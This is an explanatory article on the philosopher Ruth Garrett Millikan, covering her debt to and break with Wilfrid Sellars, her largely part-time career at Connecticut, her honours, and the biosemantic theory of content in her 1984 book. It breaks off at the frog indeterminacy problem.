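# Ruth Garrett Millikan: her education, career, books and honours

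## What did Millikan study, and what did she take from Wilfrid Sellars?

Ruth Garrett Millikan (born 1933) is an American philosopher of mind, language and biology who spent most of her career at the University of Connecticut. She mainly asks how thoughts and words can be about things. She answers by looking at their history, particularly at what earlier thoughts and words of the same type did that explains why people and animals kept producing them.

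Suppose a man believes that there is milk in his refrigerator, but his daughter finished it at breakfast. His belief is still about milk. Philosophers call this property of being about something *intentionality*, and thoughts, sentences and signals all have it. The belief is also a *representation*, a state or sign that stands for something and can be accurate or mistaken. A state of the man's brain has causes and effects like any other physical state, but it is not obvious how a physical state could be wrong, or how it could be about milk that is not there. Millikan accepts *naturalism*, the view that science can explain mind and meaning as parts of the natural world, so she has to explain how one part of nature can be about another and misrepresent it.

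Millikan grew up in Swarthmore, Pennsylvania, where her father taught physics. Her mother held a doctorate in paleontology, which Lawlor (2005) suggests in the encyclopedia entry *Millikan, Ruth Garrett* may have inclined Millikan towards Darwin. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists an A.B. from Oberlin College in 1955, a teaching assistantship at Yale in 1961–62 and a Yale PhD in 1969. Her teacher at Yale was Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989), who left for the University of Pittsburgh in 1963, while she was still a doctoral student. By then she had begun her first teaching post, at Connecticut.

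### Sellars on knowledge, meaning and picturing

Sellars wanted to combine the view of human beings as persons who think, act and answer for what they say with the scientific view of them as physical organisms. O'Shea (2012), in *Prospects for a Stereoscopic Vision of our Thinking Nature*, presents the hardest part as finding a place in nature for thinking that is subject to norms, or standards of correctness. Three of Sellars's ideas about this problem are important for Millikan.

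Sellars is best known for attacking what he called the myth of the given, the idea, held by many empiricists, that knowledge rests on experiences that carry their own meaning. On this view, someone who sees a red patch knows that it is red without having learned anything first. Sellars replied that "all awareness of sorts" is "a linguistic affair". Being aware of the patch as red requires the concept of red, which one gets by learning to use words. As deVries and Coates explain, he put two conditions on a report that expresses observational knowledge: the utterance must be a reliable symptom of what it reports, and the speaker must know that it is, so even a reliable smoke alarm doesn't qualify.

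Sellars thought that concepts get their content from the space of reasons rather than from raw experience. The space of reasons was his name for the network of claims that people justify, criticise and draw conclusions from, and a word gets its meaning from its role in that practice. Speakers respond to the world with words (they see a tomato and say "red"), to words with other words (from "red" they move to "coloured"), and to words with actions. In his account, thought is largely the same activity carried out internally. The rules behind these patterns prescribe what speakers should do, and Sellars compared them with the rules of chess, under which moving a rook to a certain square counts as giving check.

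Children first pick up the patterns through reward, without grasping any rule. They come to obey rules, rather than merely conform to them, when they also learn to talk about what one ought to say and do, and when that talk starts to move them to act. Statements about meaning have a practical function too. Someone who says that the German word "rot" means red is getting the hearer to use "rot" as she already uses "red".

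The third idea comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* (1921). Sellars held that true basic statements *picture* the world. He treated a statement here as a physical thing, a string of sounds or an event in the brain, and picturing as a causal relation. For example, putting the name "a" next to "is red" gives the name a certain physical character, and the right training makes speakers tend to give names that character when the objects they name are red. People who follow the rules of a language therefore build up, without aiming to, a systematic correspondence between their speech and their surroundings. This correspondence depends on very complex rules of inference, so only the whole language in use works as a map, not each sentence by itself.

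Commentators disagree about what picturing is for. Sachs, in *In Defense of Picturing*, thinks it is best understood as a theory of the non-linguistic representations animals use to find their way about, and leaves linguistic inference to what Sellars called signifying. O'Shea thinks that Sellars had both a linguistic and a biological kind of picturing in mind, and that human perception involves the two together. On either reading, Sellars left something for a naturalist to develop.

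### What she kept and what she gave up

Millikan described what she took from Sellars in a 2005 essay, *The Son and the Daughter*, which later appeared in Spanish as *El padre, el hijo y la hija* (2020). The daughter is Millikan, and the son is Robert Brandom, the American philosopher who has done most to develop Sellars's work on rules and inference. Millikan asks how she and Brandom could have ended up so far apart when they both admired Sellars. She had expected to find a flaw in the way Sellars connected Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* with his later *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which compares language to games, but she decided that the connection was sound. She thinks the problem lies in what Sellars wrote about the rules of language, where he used two comparisons that conflict.

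Sellars discussed two examples, the game of chess and the dance by which a honeybee guides its hive-mates to nectar. Some bees happened to have wiring that produced the dance, and natural selection spread this wiring through the species because it had what Sellars called survival value. No bee dances in order to satisfy a rule. Sellars thought human learning was interestingly similar, with new tendencies to behave in place of mutations and the tendency of rewarded behaviour to recur in place of selection.

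Millikan adopted Sellars's example of the bee dance but not his example of chess. She also noticed that the dance joins two of his themes, picturing and survival value, which he had mostly kept apart. The dance is a tiny map, since its form varies with the location of the nectar according to a fixed rule of projection, and this mapping helps to explain why dancing was useful. In her 1984 book, she worked out a single explanation that covers both themes, using the notions of proper function and mapping rule.

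Millikan gave up the "ought". For her, the norms of language are uses that have had survival value, and a norm in this sense is only a measure from which actual cases can depart, as an average is. A kidney that fails to filter blood falls short of what kidneys were selected to do, but saying so states a fact without assigning blame. Departures from past usage are likewise not forbidden, and some are improvements. She treats conventions similarly, as ways of doing things that spread by copying and could have taken another form. Decorating in red and green at Christmas is conventional, but nobody has to do it. Drivers do have to keep to one side of the road, but that obligation is added to the convention.

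Wittgenstein would object to this, because he held that only agreement with other people can show that someone is following a rule. On that view, nothing could make a private thought about dogs correct or incorrect without a community. Millikan replies that a person can check their own judgements against each other. They can judge the same matter by sight and by touch, from different angles, on different days and by different chains of inference, and if the results keep agreeing, that is evidence of contact with something objective. She argues that agreement with others is a special case of this self-checking. Two children who both shout "that cookie is mine" are disagreeing, so to find out whether I agree with you, I must first translate your words into a judgement of my own and compare it with the rest of what I think. A person who had learned to think would still benefit from thinking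 if they were alone on Robinson Crusoe's island.

The reply is good on the question of evidence, though a consistent set of mistakes could pass the same test. She holds that the mapping itself makes a thought correct, so her case against Wittgenstein depends on the selection history that is supposed to determine which mapping counts. She also concedes that most human concepts, such as those of the historical past, could not have developed in solitude, because testing them requires information from people in other places and times.

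There is some doubt whether the evolutionary idea was already in Sellars's work. O'Shea reports that Brandom questioned this in a 2009 seminar, because Sellars's late paper "Mental Events" (1981) described animal minds mainly in terms of learned associations, which by themselves would give causes but no standard of correctness. O'Shea answers that the same paper attributes the bees' map-making to natural selection, and that Sellars did mean to distinguish correct from incorrect animal representations, if only in outline. Millikan then turned the outline into a theory. In *Reply to Alison Springle*, Millikan (2025) recalls from talking with Sellars that he came to believe what later became Brandom's position. She thinks he "faltered" near the end of his life by trying to understand animal thought on a similar model, and adds that he unfortunately did not know the work of James Gibson, the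 psychologist who studied perception as a guide to action.

### The quarrel with Brandom

Brandom's position is called *inferentialism*. It holds that a claim's meaning depends on what follows from it, what would justify it and what it rules out. In *Making It Explicit* (1994) he began from a fault he saw in Sellars. If accepting a norm is only being disposed to make certain moves and to punish others who do not, then whatever the community is disposed to accept will be correct. This is harmless for some norms, since a people cannot all be wrong about what counts as a proper greeting among them, but everyone could be wrong about whether the sun will collapse. Mistakes can also be punished rightly or wrongly, so an appeal to punishment brings in a further norm. Brandom concluded that there are "norms all the way down", and that only communities, never lone individuals, have original intentionality.

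Millikan accepts the first half of this, that norms of thought must go beyond anyone's dispositions. Selection history gives her such norms, since a mechanism can have been selected for something that it is now disposed to get wrong. She then uses the point against the comparison with games, which Brandom had kept in his talk of "scorekeeping". If all the players and officials count a basket as two points, it is two points. She thinks the comparison hides how thought about the sun differs, since agreement cannot make such a thought correct.

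Despite their quarrel, Millikan and Brandom both explain meaning by use and reject the idea that representation comes before use. Millikan argues that a state has no truth conditions unless something uses it. They disagree about who or what the user can be. Brandom requires a participant in a social practice, while Millikan also allows another bee or a mechanism inside the same head.

She returned to the subject in *Confessions of a Renegade Daughter* (2016), which grew out of a centenary conference on Sellars in Dublin. In a review of *Sellars and His Legacy*, Rottschaefer describes three departures from Sellars that she confesses to. She grounded the norms of thought in biology, where Sellars had relied on the psychology of conditioning. She explained intentionality by picturing instead of by rules of inference, and separated representations that describe from representations that direct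 action, a step she says Sellars resisted. And she no longer accepted inferentialism, "at least not at the base". Her example here is Helen Keller, the American writer who was deaf and blind from infancy. Keller identified things by methods quite unlike those of the people she talked with, yet they understood one another. Millikan argues that communication therefore requires people to agree in their judgements, but not to reach them in the same way. This is a strong case against anyone who ties the meaning of a word to a single set of moves from perception to speech. It is weaker against an inferentialist who allows speakers to differ in some of their inferences, because Keller, once she had a language, drew many of the same conclusions as everyone else.

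Rottschaefer classes Millikan as a "right-wing" Sellarsian, along with David Rosenthal, Johanna Seibt and himself. Right-wing Sellarsians accept Sellars's view that science is the measure of what exists, and they use science to explain the mind. Left-wing Sellarsians, including Richard Rorty, John McDowell and Brandom, keep his idea of the "space of reasons" but regret his scientism. O'Shea, who uses the same labels, thinks the split reflects a real tension in Sellars's thought and has tried to take a middle position.

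Willem deVries also wants to bring Sellars's followers back together. His essay "All in the Family" appeared with Millikan's reply in *Millikan and Her Critics*, whose editors summarise the exchange (Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford, 2013). DeVries holds that Millikan and Brandom are both recognisable heirs of Sellars who have each developed one half of his philosophy, she the causal order and he the rational order. He thinks both should move closer to their Sellarsian roots. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of the volume takes him to suggest that the two may even exaggerate how distinct the halves are.

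DeVries argues that a pattern in speech can exist because selection favoured it or because a community endorses it, and that Millikan has studied only the first possibility. For deVries, real inference requires speakers who grasp the rules they follow. If, as deVries holds, intentionality requires reasoning and reasoning requires community norms, her account would leave out the intentionality it set out to explain.

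Millikan answers that people learn much of language without being corrected, and that a speaker who makes a mistake has usually failed in a purpose of their own, which may include talking as others do. For most words, the only stable rules of use a learner can grasp are those that map the words onto the world. The community matters because people perceive things through other people's speech, much as they do through light and sound.

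DeVries's argument depends on the premise that nothing has intentionality unless it can reason. Millikan has no reason to accept this, since on her theory even a bee's dance can be wrong. His argument is stronger for human beings who criticise their own inferences, which bees do not do. This fits O'Shea's suggestion that one could accept Millikan's account of animal representation and still hold, with Sellars, that norms of reasoning are of a different and irreducible kind. Millikan has not adopted this position. As Ryder and colleagues report her reply to deVries, she has "grave doubts" about the autonomy of reason, and sees no need to go outside the causal order even when people talk about their own talk.

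## What posts did she hold, and how did recognition come?

Millikan worked out her departures from Sellars while working mostly part-time. Going by the dates in her CV, she worked full-time for only about ten years, two at the start of her career and eight near the end. The table lists her main appointments. A tenured post is permanent, and a tenure-track post can lead to one.

| Years | Institution | Post | Time | Tenure status |
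|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962–64 | Connecticut | Instructor | Full | Tenure track |
| 1969–71 | Berea College | Assistant professor | Half | Tenure track |
| 1971–72 | Western Michigan | Assistant professor | Two-thirds | Tenure track |
| 1977–83 | Connecticut | Adjunct lecturer, philosophy and women's studies | – | – |
| 1983–88 | Connecticut | Associate professor | Half | Off the tenure track |
| 1988–91 | Connecticut | Full professor | Half | Off the tenure track |
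| 1992–96 | Connecticut | Full professor | Half | Off the tenure track |
| 1993–96 | Michigan | Full professor | Half | Tenured |
| 1996–2004 | Connecticut | Full professor | Full | Tenured |
| 2004–07 | Connecticut | Emeritus professor | Spring terms | – |
| Autumn 2007 | Utrecht | Belle van Zuylen Chair in the Humanities | – | – |

Millikan had no post from 1964 to 1969, while she was still a doctoral student, or from 1972 to 1977. In *Millikan, Ruth Garrett*, Lawlor reports that Millikan described herself as a "faculty housewife" early in her career, and that she raised four children before she published a book. Her list of articles has only two items from before 1984. The first is "An Evolutionist Approach to Language", published in 1979 while she was an adjunct, and the other is a short commentary on the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

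In 1984 she published *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. She had turned 50 on 19 December 1983 and held a half-time post that could not lead to tenure. Ryder and colleagues point out that the book already contained many of the views she defended in later decades, along with her arguments for them. She must therefore have done much of her basic thinking while she was an adjunct or had no academic job.

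In February 2012 she gave "Accidents", her John Dewey Lecture for the American Philosophical Association, an invited talk in which a senior philosopher reflects on their career. Leiter (2014), in *Millikan’s Dewey Lecture*, recommended it on his philosophy blog as interesting "both historically/sociologically and philosophically".

Connecticut promoted her to full professor in 1988, but the post was still half-time and off the tenure track. She spent 1991–92, the year missing from the table, as a fellow at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences at Stanford. The center's *Ruth Garrett Millikan* connects her second book, the 1993 collection *White Queen Psychology*, with that fellowship. In September 1992 she spent a week at the University of Michigan as philosopher-in-residence, and the following year Michigan gave her half of a tenured professorship. She kept her half-time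 post at Connecticut and worked for both universities for three years.

The University of Connecticut finally gave her a tenured full-time post in 1996, when she was 62. That December she took part in a symposium on the tenure process for women, organised by the American Philosophical Association's Committee on Women. The university gave her research awards in 1997 and 1998 and named her Board of Trustees Distinguished Professor in 2001.

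Millikan was a research professor in Stockholm for the first half of 1998. She became emeritus in 2004 and taught in the spring terms until 2007. She spent that autumn at Utrecht, where her inaugural lecture was about how children can learn a language before they can think about other people's thoughts. In 2008 and 2009 she taught at week-long meetings on her work in Berlin and Cologne, and she was still publishing articles at 90.

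### Where the biographies disagree

One online chronology keeps her at Berea until 1972 and puts her year at Western Michigan in 1972–73, a year later than her CV does. The CV is probably more reliable because she compiled it herself, although it contains mistakes, such as listing talks in both New York and Atlanta on 28 December 1996.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Ruth Millikan* (2017), the text that accompanied her Rolf Schock Prize, contains a more misleading error. It says that she began her career part-time at Connecticut and laid the foundations of her research in those early years, but she began there in 1962 in a full-time, tenure-track post. UConn Today, the university's news site, used almost the same words in its report of the prize, so it hardly counts as independent support. The description fits her second period at Connecticut, from 1977, much better, and the Academy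 may have confused the two periods.

The Academy also wrote that after 1984 she "chose to remain" at Connecticut for the rest of her career. This omits her three years at Michigan, though she never left Connecticut for another university. The Academy says her mother's doctorate was in geology, while Lawlor says it was in paleontology.

### How fast did recognition come?

The Academy wrote that the 1984 book "quickly brought her fame". But Crawford Elder, a colleague and former head of her department, said in UConn Today's *Philosopher Ruth Millikan Inducted to American Academy of Arts and Sciences* that her work had to wait "a long, long time" for the recognition it deserved. Both were praising her on the occasion of an honour, and neither gave dates. Her CV gives dates, and its list of invited lectures makes it possible to check both accounts.

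Her list of talks begins in autumn 1984, when she defended the book over five evenings at the Boston Cognitive Science Seminar, so at least one group of specialists took it seriously at once. Wider interest took a little longer. She lists two talks in 1985, five in 1986 and eighteen in 1987, eight of them on a tour of Australia that July. In 1986 she also published articles in three prominent journals, the *Philosophical Review*, *Noûs* and *Mind*, and *The Philosophers' Annual* chose the one in *Mind* as one of the ten best philosophy papers of the year.

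Lehigh University held a workshop on Millikan's work in 1990, and the University of Montreal held another in 1991. In 1994 the Spanish government paid for a conference on her philosophy in Madrid, and the Dutch government paid for one in Nijmegen. Few philosophers get this kind of attention within ten years of a first book. This attention supports the Academy's account if "quickly" means about three years and "fame" means fame among people who work on mind, language and biology.

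Her jobs improved much more slowly. She became an associate professor in 1983, before the book was out, and was not promoted again until 1988. She was still working half-time and off the tenure track at Connecticut when the two governments were funding conferences about her. She got her first tenured post at Michigan, nine years after the book, and one at Connecticut three years later.

This seems to favour Elder, but jobs are an uncertain measure of reputation. A half-time post may have suited her, and the Academy's phrase "chose to remain" suggests she could have gone elsewhere. Her CV lists the posts she held, but not the ones she turned down or failed to get.

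The major honours came later still. She won the Jean Nicod Prize 18 years after the book, entered the American Academy of Arts and Sciences after 30 years and won the Rolf Schock Prize after 33. Leiter thought the Academy had elected her "rather late". She was 83 when she won the Schock Prize, but that is weaker evidence of neglect because the prize often goes to old philosophers. W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam were also in their eighties when they won it.

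Recognition may have been slow partly because her 1984 book was hard to read. Ryder and colleagues write that many readers struggled with it and that it gave her a reputation as a "difficult" philosopher. They think her later, more expansive writing shows that this reputation is undeserved, or at least greatly exaggerated. In 1989 the *Journal of Philosophy* published her article "Biosemantics", which offered a shorter way into her theory. Since 1994 editors have reprinted it in more than a dozen anthologies, including translations, so students could learn about her ideas without reading the 1984 book.

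The Academy was also writing about her fame, while Elder was writing about the recognition her work deserved. Elder thinks she had solved a problem more than 2,000 years old, so a busy lecture schedule would not satisfy him. The dates fit both accounts, because specialists noticed her within a few years, but secure employment and the largest honours took decades.

### The main honours

Oxford University invited her to give the Gareth Evans Memorial Lecture in April 1991. The lecture commemorates a British philosopher of language and mind who died in 1980, aged 34. Millikan spoke about the content of perception, and *Mind* printed the paper in its centenary issue that year. She was a fitting choice because, as Lawlor explains, she agreed with Evans that thinking about an objective world requires some ability to recognise the same thing again.

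In 1992–93 she was president of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology, an American association for people who work across the two fields. She had spoken at its meetings since 1985 and served on its executive committee. She already had an audience outside philosophy departments, and in the same years she lectured to psychologists, cognitive scientists and students of animal behaviour.

In 2002 France's national research organisation, the Centre National de la Recherche Scientifique, awarded Millikan the Jean Nicod Prize, which goes to philosophers of mind and to cognitive scientists with philosophical interests. Winners give a series of lectures in Paris, and the five she gave between 3 and 12 June became a book. In 2006 the Society for Women in Philosophy gave her its Distinguished Woman in Philosophy award.

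In 2014 she joined the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, an honorary society that elects its own members. The Academy's *Ruth Garrett Millikan* credits her with "originating a biologically-grounded approach to language and thought". It gives most weight to the 1984 book, but also highlights the theory of concepts in *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000).

She won two prizes in 2017. One was the Nicholas Rescher Prize for Systematic Philosophy, which the University of Pittsburgh awards, according to the Blog of the APA's *Awards Roundup Spring 2017* (2017). Sellars had left Yale for Pittsburgh, and Brandom has spent his career there, so the university is the one most closely associated with the opposing side in the dispute among Sellars's followers. A prize for systematic work suits Millikan, who, as the Swedish Academy put it, likes to stress that philosophical problems cannot be solved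 one at a time.

The other was the Rolf Schock Prize in Logic and Philosophy. Schock, a philosopher and artist who died in 1986, left money for four prizes, in logic and philosophy, mathematics, the visual arts and music. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences chooses the winners of the first two. Each 2017 prize was worth 500,000 kronor (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2017). The Academy honoured Millikan for "ground-breaking theories" of biological function and of "the biological foundations of thought and language". It said the prize was for the theory as a whole, which she had developed over several books and many articles, rather than for any single work.

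Her department described the prize as the equivalent of a Nobel for analytic philosophy. That is university publicity, but the earlier winners make the comparison reasonable. The University of Connecticut's *Ruth Millikan* lists all ten: Quine, Michael Dummett, Dana Scott, John Rawls, Saul Kripke, Solomon Feferman, Jaakko Hintikka, Thomas Nagel, Putnam and Derek Parfit. All are men, so Millikan was the first woman to win the prize in logic and philosophy. The linguist Irene Heim became the second in 2024, when she shared it with Hans Kamp.

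Yale awarded Millikan its Wilbur Cross Medal for scholarship in October 2019, fifty years after her doctorate. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Graduate school of arts and sciences* describes the medal as the graduate school's highest honour, given each year to alumni for scholarship, teaching, academic administration and public service. Tamar Gendler, a philosopher and Yale dean, called Millikan "a legendary figure in American philosophy" in Yale Daily News' *Graduate school alumni receive Cross Medals* (2019). Gendler said her own first article after her doctorate was a commentary on a paper by Millikan.

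The University of Connecticut now has a graduate fellowship named after Millikan. Anonymous donors endowed it in 2017, and her admirers, friends and colleagues have continued to add to the fund, according to the university's *The Ruth Garrett Millikan Graduate Research Fellowship*. Dennett was the main speaker at the launch on 30 April 2018. The dean of the graduate school also spoke, arguing that philosophy students need time free from employment and teaching to think hard about anything, as Uncommon Ground's *Honoring Ruth Millikan* (2018) reports. Holders don't have to work on Millikan's own subjects. The first, in 2018, used the fellowship to finish a dissertation on Descartes's doctrine of creation, and one of the two holders in 2022 was writing about negation in the Buddhist philosopher Nagarjuna and the Daoist Zhuangzi.

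## How does her 1984 book explain what thoughts and words are about?

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, Millikan gives a single account of intentionality for thoughts and words. Jacob (2015), in *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, finds it particularly impressive that the account covers both. A thought can be wrong, like the belief about the missing milk, so it cannot simply be about whatever caused it. A walker in thick fog may see a cow and think there is a horse ahead. If his thought were about its cause, it would be a true thought about a cow.

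The American philosopher Fred Dretske had offered a more careful theory in 1981. He held that a sign carries information about a property only if the two vary together as a matter of natural law. Jacob explains that error remains a puzzle on this theory, because a sign that can never occur without the property can never misrepresent it. But a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A broken thermometer, for example, is still for measuring temperature. Millikan therefore looked for functions in nature and used them to explain what thoughts and words are about.

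Philosophers now call theories of this type *teleosemantics*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, what a representation is about depends, in these theories, on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Millikan calls her own version *biosemantics*.

### Functions without a designer

The book takes two chapters to define a proper function. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough version in two conditions. For an item A to have F as a proper function, it must meet at least one of them, and meeting one is nearly enough:

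1. A is a copy of earlier items, or a copy of a copy. Those items did F, partly because of the properties that A has copied from them, and A exists because they did it.
2. A is the product of a device that has F as its own proper function and that, in the circumstances, normally gets F done by producing things like A.

A heart gets its function through copying. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and pass on the genes for hearts, so pumping is a *direct* proper function of hearts today. Earlier hearts also thumped, but the noise didn't help spread those genes, so thumping is not a function.

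A chameleon's skin shows how something new can have a *derived* function. The mechanism that changes the skin has the direct function of matching it to the animal's surroundings, which hides the animal from predators. On an unfamiliar surface, the mechanism may produce a pattern that no chameleon has ever had. This new pattern still has the function of hiding the chameleon, because it derives that function from the mechanism that made it. If the mechanism goes wrong and turns the skin green on brown bark, the green skin has the same function but fails to perform it. Many human thoughts are also new, and with derived functions Millikan can hold that they too can succeed or fail.

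Before the book appeared, the American philosopher Robert Cummins had argued that only artefacts have purposes. In Ryder and colleagues' account, he challenged others to explain what sense it makes to say that an object is *supposed* to do something if nobody made it for that purpose. Cummins defined a biological function as anything a part does that contributes to a capacity of the larger system, and let investigators choose the capacity that interests them. On this definition, a part cannot have a function it is unable to perform.

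Millikan mainly objects that this leaves out defective things. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, and a badly made can opener may never open a can, but they are still a heart and a can opener. Their resemblance to working examples doesn't explain why, since driftwood can look just like an oar without being one. As with the kidney that fails to filter blood, the standard comes from history. The diseased heart exists because earlier hearts pumped, so nobody had to design it to pump.

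Millikan also thinks that people often describe a thing's design when they believe they are describing how it works. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she gives the example of the circuit diagram that comes with a clothes dryer. The diagram shows how the makers intended the dryer to behave, which is why it is useful when the dryer breaks.

Millikan has met Cummins's challenge if he only wanted a sense of "supposed to" that needs no designer. She has not refuted his own notion of function, nor does she try to. She thinks it helps explain what it is to function *as* something. Clouds, for example, function as rain-makers in the water cycle without having any purpose. In a later comparison of two notions of function, she called arguing over the one correct analysis "quite pointless".

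Her definition implies that if scattered molecules formed an exact double of you by accident, its heart would have no function and its scratching would have no purpose, because neither would have the right history. Many people find this absurd. Millikan replies that she is offering a theoretical definition, like the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, and that imaginary cases don't refute definitions of this kind. William Harvey could discover what the heart is for without knowing about natural selection, just as people could recognise water before they knew any chemistry. She compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which looks like gold but is something else.

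This fairly answers the charge that she has misdescribed the ordinary concept. But as she says herself, a theoretical definition is only as good as the explanations it makes possible, so the case for proper functions depends on how well they explain representation.

### How a bee's dance can be wrong

In Millikan's theory, one mechanism, the *producer*, makes a representation and another, the *consumer*, uses it. They can be in two animals or in one brain, and they can share parts. Some representations, such as desires and commands, have the function of getting the consumer to bring something about. Others, such as beliefs and reports, help the consumer do its job by corresponding to how things are. A belief or report represents one of the consumer's *Normal conditions*, the conditions one has to mention to explain how the consumer succeeded in the past.

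Normal conditions need not be common. Millikan imagines someone throwing every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space. Most mice would then be in a near-vacuum, but that would not make a vacuum the right setting for judging what Amos's body and behaviour are for. The relevant conditions are those in which the behaviour of earlier mice helped them survive.

The honeybee's dance, an example Millikan took from Sellars, shows how these ideas fit together. A returning bee runs in a straight line up or across the comb, waggling as she goes. The angle of her run from the vertical corresponds to the angle between the sun and the nectar, and the run's length corresponds to the distance. To use invented numbers, suppose each second of waggling corresponds to 500 metres. A two-second run at 40 degrees to the right of vertical then maps onto nectar 1,000 metres away, 40 degrees to the right of the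 sun. A three-second run at 60 degrees maps onto nectar 1,500 metres away at 60 degrees.

This systematic correspondence is the *mapping rule*. The consumers are the mechanisms in the watching bees that turn the dance into a direction of flight, and part of their function is to get the bees to nectar. They have succeeded in the past because there was nectar at the location the rule assigns to the dance, so the dance represents nectar at that location.

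Suppose that a bee finds nectar 1,000 metres away at 40 degrees, but a fault in her nervous system makes her dance at 90 degrees. The other bees fly 1,000 metres in the wrong direction and find nothing. The nectar at 40 degrees caused the dance, so a theory that identified content with cause would count the dance as correct. On Millikan's theory the dance is false, because the rule that explains past successes maps it onto a place where there is no nectar. The rule also covers new cases, so a dance indicating nectar at exactly 73 degrees and 1,130 metres would be true or false even if no bee had ever performed it before.

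Nicholas Shea, a British philosopher, objected that the mere existence of a mathematical correspondence explains nothing, because one can always find some rule that pairs bee dances with places. He thought the explanation lies in natural relations among the dances and among the places. Millikan largely accepted this and said she had meant natural relations all along.

Michael Rescorla questioned whether explaining what bees do requires any mention of truth. He thinks that psychologists need truth conditions to explain human behaviour, but that biologists can explain the bees' dance without them. Millikan replied that such critics never say, without circular reasoning, what truth conditions contribute in psychology. She also has a reasonable answer about bees. The wiring of the watching bees explains why they flew at 90 degrees, but explaining why they went hungry also requires mentioning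 that the dance failed to match the location of the nectar.

### Why a false alarm still means danger

Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn the colony, and the others take cover. The slap's function is to help them escape danger, which it can do only when there is danger to escape. Danger is therefore the Normal condition that matters, even if it is rare. Suppose a nervous beaver slaps ten times in a month and a predator is near only once. The colony loses only some feeding time to the nine false alarms, while the other slap saves lives. A theory based on statistics would have trouble explaining why the slap means danger, because most of the slaps occur when there is none.

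Millikan used cautious signals like this in her 1989 article "Biosemantics". The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* present her argument as a reply to Dretske. She argues that many representations are not reliable natural signs of anything, so their content must come from how their consumers use them.

Beavers also need oxygen to swim away, so any full explanation of their escapes must include it. But the slap does not mean that there is oxygen, because no mapping rule connects the two. The time and place of a slap should match those of the danger, while nothing about the slap varies with the oxygen supply. Millikan's theory needs the mapping rule because, with Normal conditions alone, every signal would represent everything that its users need to survive.

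### Words as things that people copy

Millikan extends the account to language by treating words and grammatical forms as things that people copy from each other. She supposes that a language device normally keeps spreading only because it serves some stable function, and that speakers keep using it only if hearers keep responding to it in a fairly stable way. Here the speaker is the producer and the hearer is the consumer.

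Suppose one driver tells another that the bridge ahead is closed. The second driver believes it and turns round, which saves her a wasted journey. If people got nothing from believing such reports, they would stop believing them, and speakers would then have little reason to make them. People keep using sentences of this form because they give hearers true beliefs often enough to benefit both hearers and speakers. Someone can use the same words to lie, but the lie works only because hearers have usually done well by believing what people tell them. Even then, the sentence's function is to give hearers true beliefs, since that is why sentences of its kind remain in use.

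Copying also determines which word someone has used. A child who pronounces "sin" like "thin" is copying "sin", so she has mispronounced that word rather than correctly pronounced "thin". Similarly, if a glacier happened to scratch the shape of "green" into a rock, the scratches would not be a word.

The book has four parts. The first defines proper functions and applies them to language, and the second develops a general theory of signs and how they correspond to the world. The third deals with expressions that have given philosophers trouble, including descriptions, "exists" and "believes that". The fourth, on identity, covers what makes something the same thing over time and how a thinker can know that she has kept track of it. Epstein (2006), in *Review of Ruth Millikan, Language*, instead divides the book into three projects: a theory of functions, a theory of language and representation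 built on it, and applications to many other topics.

### Objections from Pietroski and Neander

Millikan's emphasis on consumers sometimes gives surprising results. In 1992 Paul Pietroski described an imaginary creature with an inner state that is triggered by dawn light. The state makes the creature walk uphill towards the light, while its predators stay in the valley at that hour. The state spread through the species because it kept these creatures away from predators. On Millikan's theory it therefore means something like "no predators this way", although most people would say that it is about the light. The theory gives this result even if the creature has never seen a predator and could not recognise one.

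Peter Godfrey-Smith, an Australian philosopher, raised the general worry behind this case in *Millikan and Her Critics*. A state can be a response to one thing but useful because of another, when a common cause makes the two occur together. In such cases, Millikan takes the state to be about the useful thing, even if that is remote from anything the producer can detect.

According to Ryder and colleagues, Millikan replies that people often represent things they cannot detect. For example, someone who sees dark clouds and believes that it will rain is not responding to the rain, which hasn't fallen yet. She also says that Pietroski's case sounds wrong partly because he gives the whole creature a content that belongs only to a mechanism inside it.

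The comparison with beliefs about the future answers Godfrey-Smith's general worry well, because nobody thinks that a belief that it will rain is really about clouds. It is less helpful with Pietroski's creature, because a person who expects rain can recognise it when it comes, while the creature can't do anything else with the idea of a predator. Moving the content from the creature to a mechanism makes the result less strange, but it leaves open what the creature itself perceives. To say that it perceives light, Millikan needs to find another consumer in the creature that uses some state as a sign of light, and Pietroski can tell his story so that there isn't one.

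Karen Neander would look to the producer instead. She argued that sensory systems have *response functions*, meaning that their function is to respond to one thing by doing another. On this view, a sensory state has the function of carrying information about whatever the system is supposed to respond to. This gives the answer most people want in Pietroski's case, since the creature's eyes respond to light.

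Millikan had long resisted saying that representations "have the function of indicating". In *Troubles with Wagner's Reading of Millikan*, she had already remarked that philosophers usually have good reason to avoid it. For her, a function is an effect that something is supposed to have, while carrying information depends on where a thing came from and how it is now related to other things.

Millikan's main argument against Neander is about beliefs that are true by luck. Suppose someone concludes from bad evidence that Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and he happens to be there. The belief carries no information about Dennett, because the believer would have held it even if he were elsewhere. But it is true, and if she goes next door to talk to him, it will serve her as well as a belief based on good evidence. Millikan concludes that selection favours mechanisms for producing true representations,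 however they produce them.

The argument shows that a representation can be true without carrying information, which is a problem for defining all content by information. It is a weaker objection to Neander, who made her claim only about the senses. A frog may get one meal by luck, but luck can't explain why frogs' eyes have worked for millions of years. They worked because they responded to passing insects, so it is natural to count responding to insects among their functions. Millikan could accept this and still hold that consumers determine when a sensory state is correct.

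### The frog papers and the rescue of proper functions

The usual test case for teleosemantics is the frog. A frog flicks its tongue at small dark moving things, which in the wild are mostly flies, but it also snaps at lead pellets. The signal in its optic nerve could mean that there is a fly, some food or a small dark moving thing. These went together in the frog's evolutionary history, so it is hard to see how selection could determine which one the signal means. Bergman (2021) calls this an indeterminacy problem and finds that the simpler versions of teleosemantics tend to run into it.

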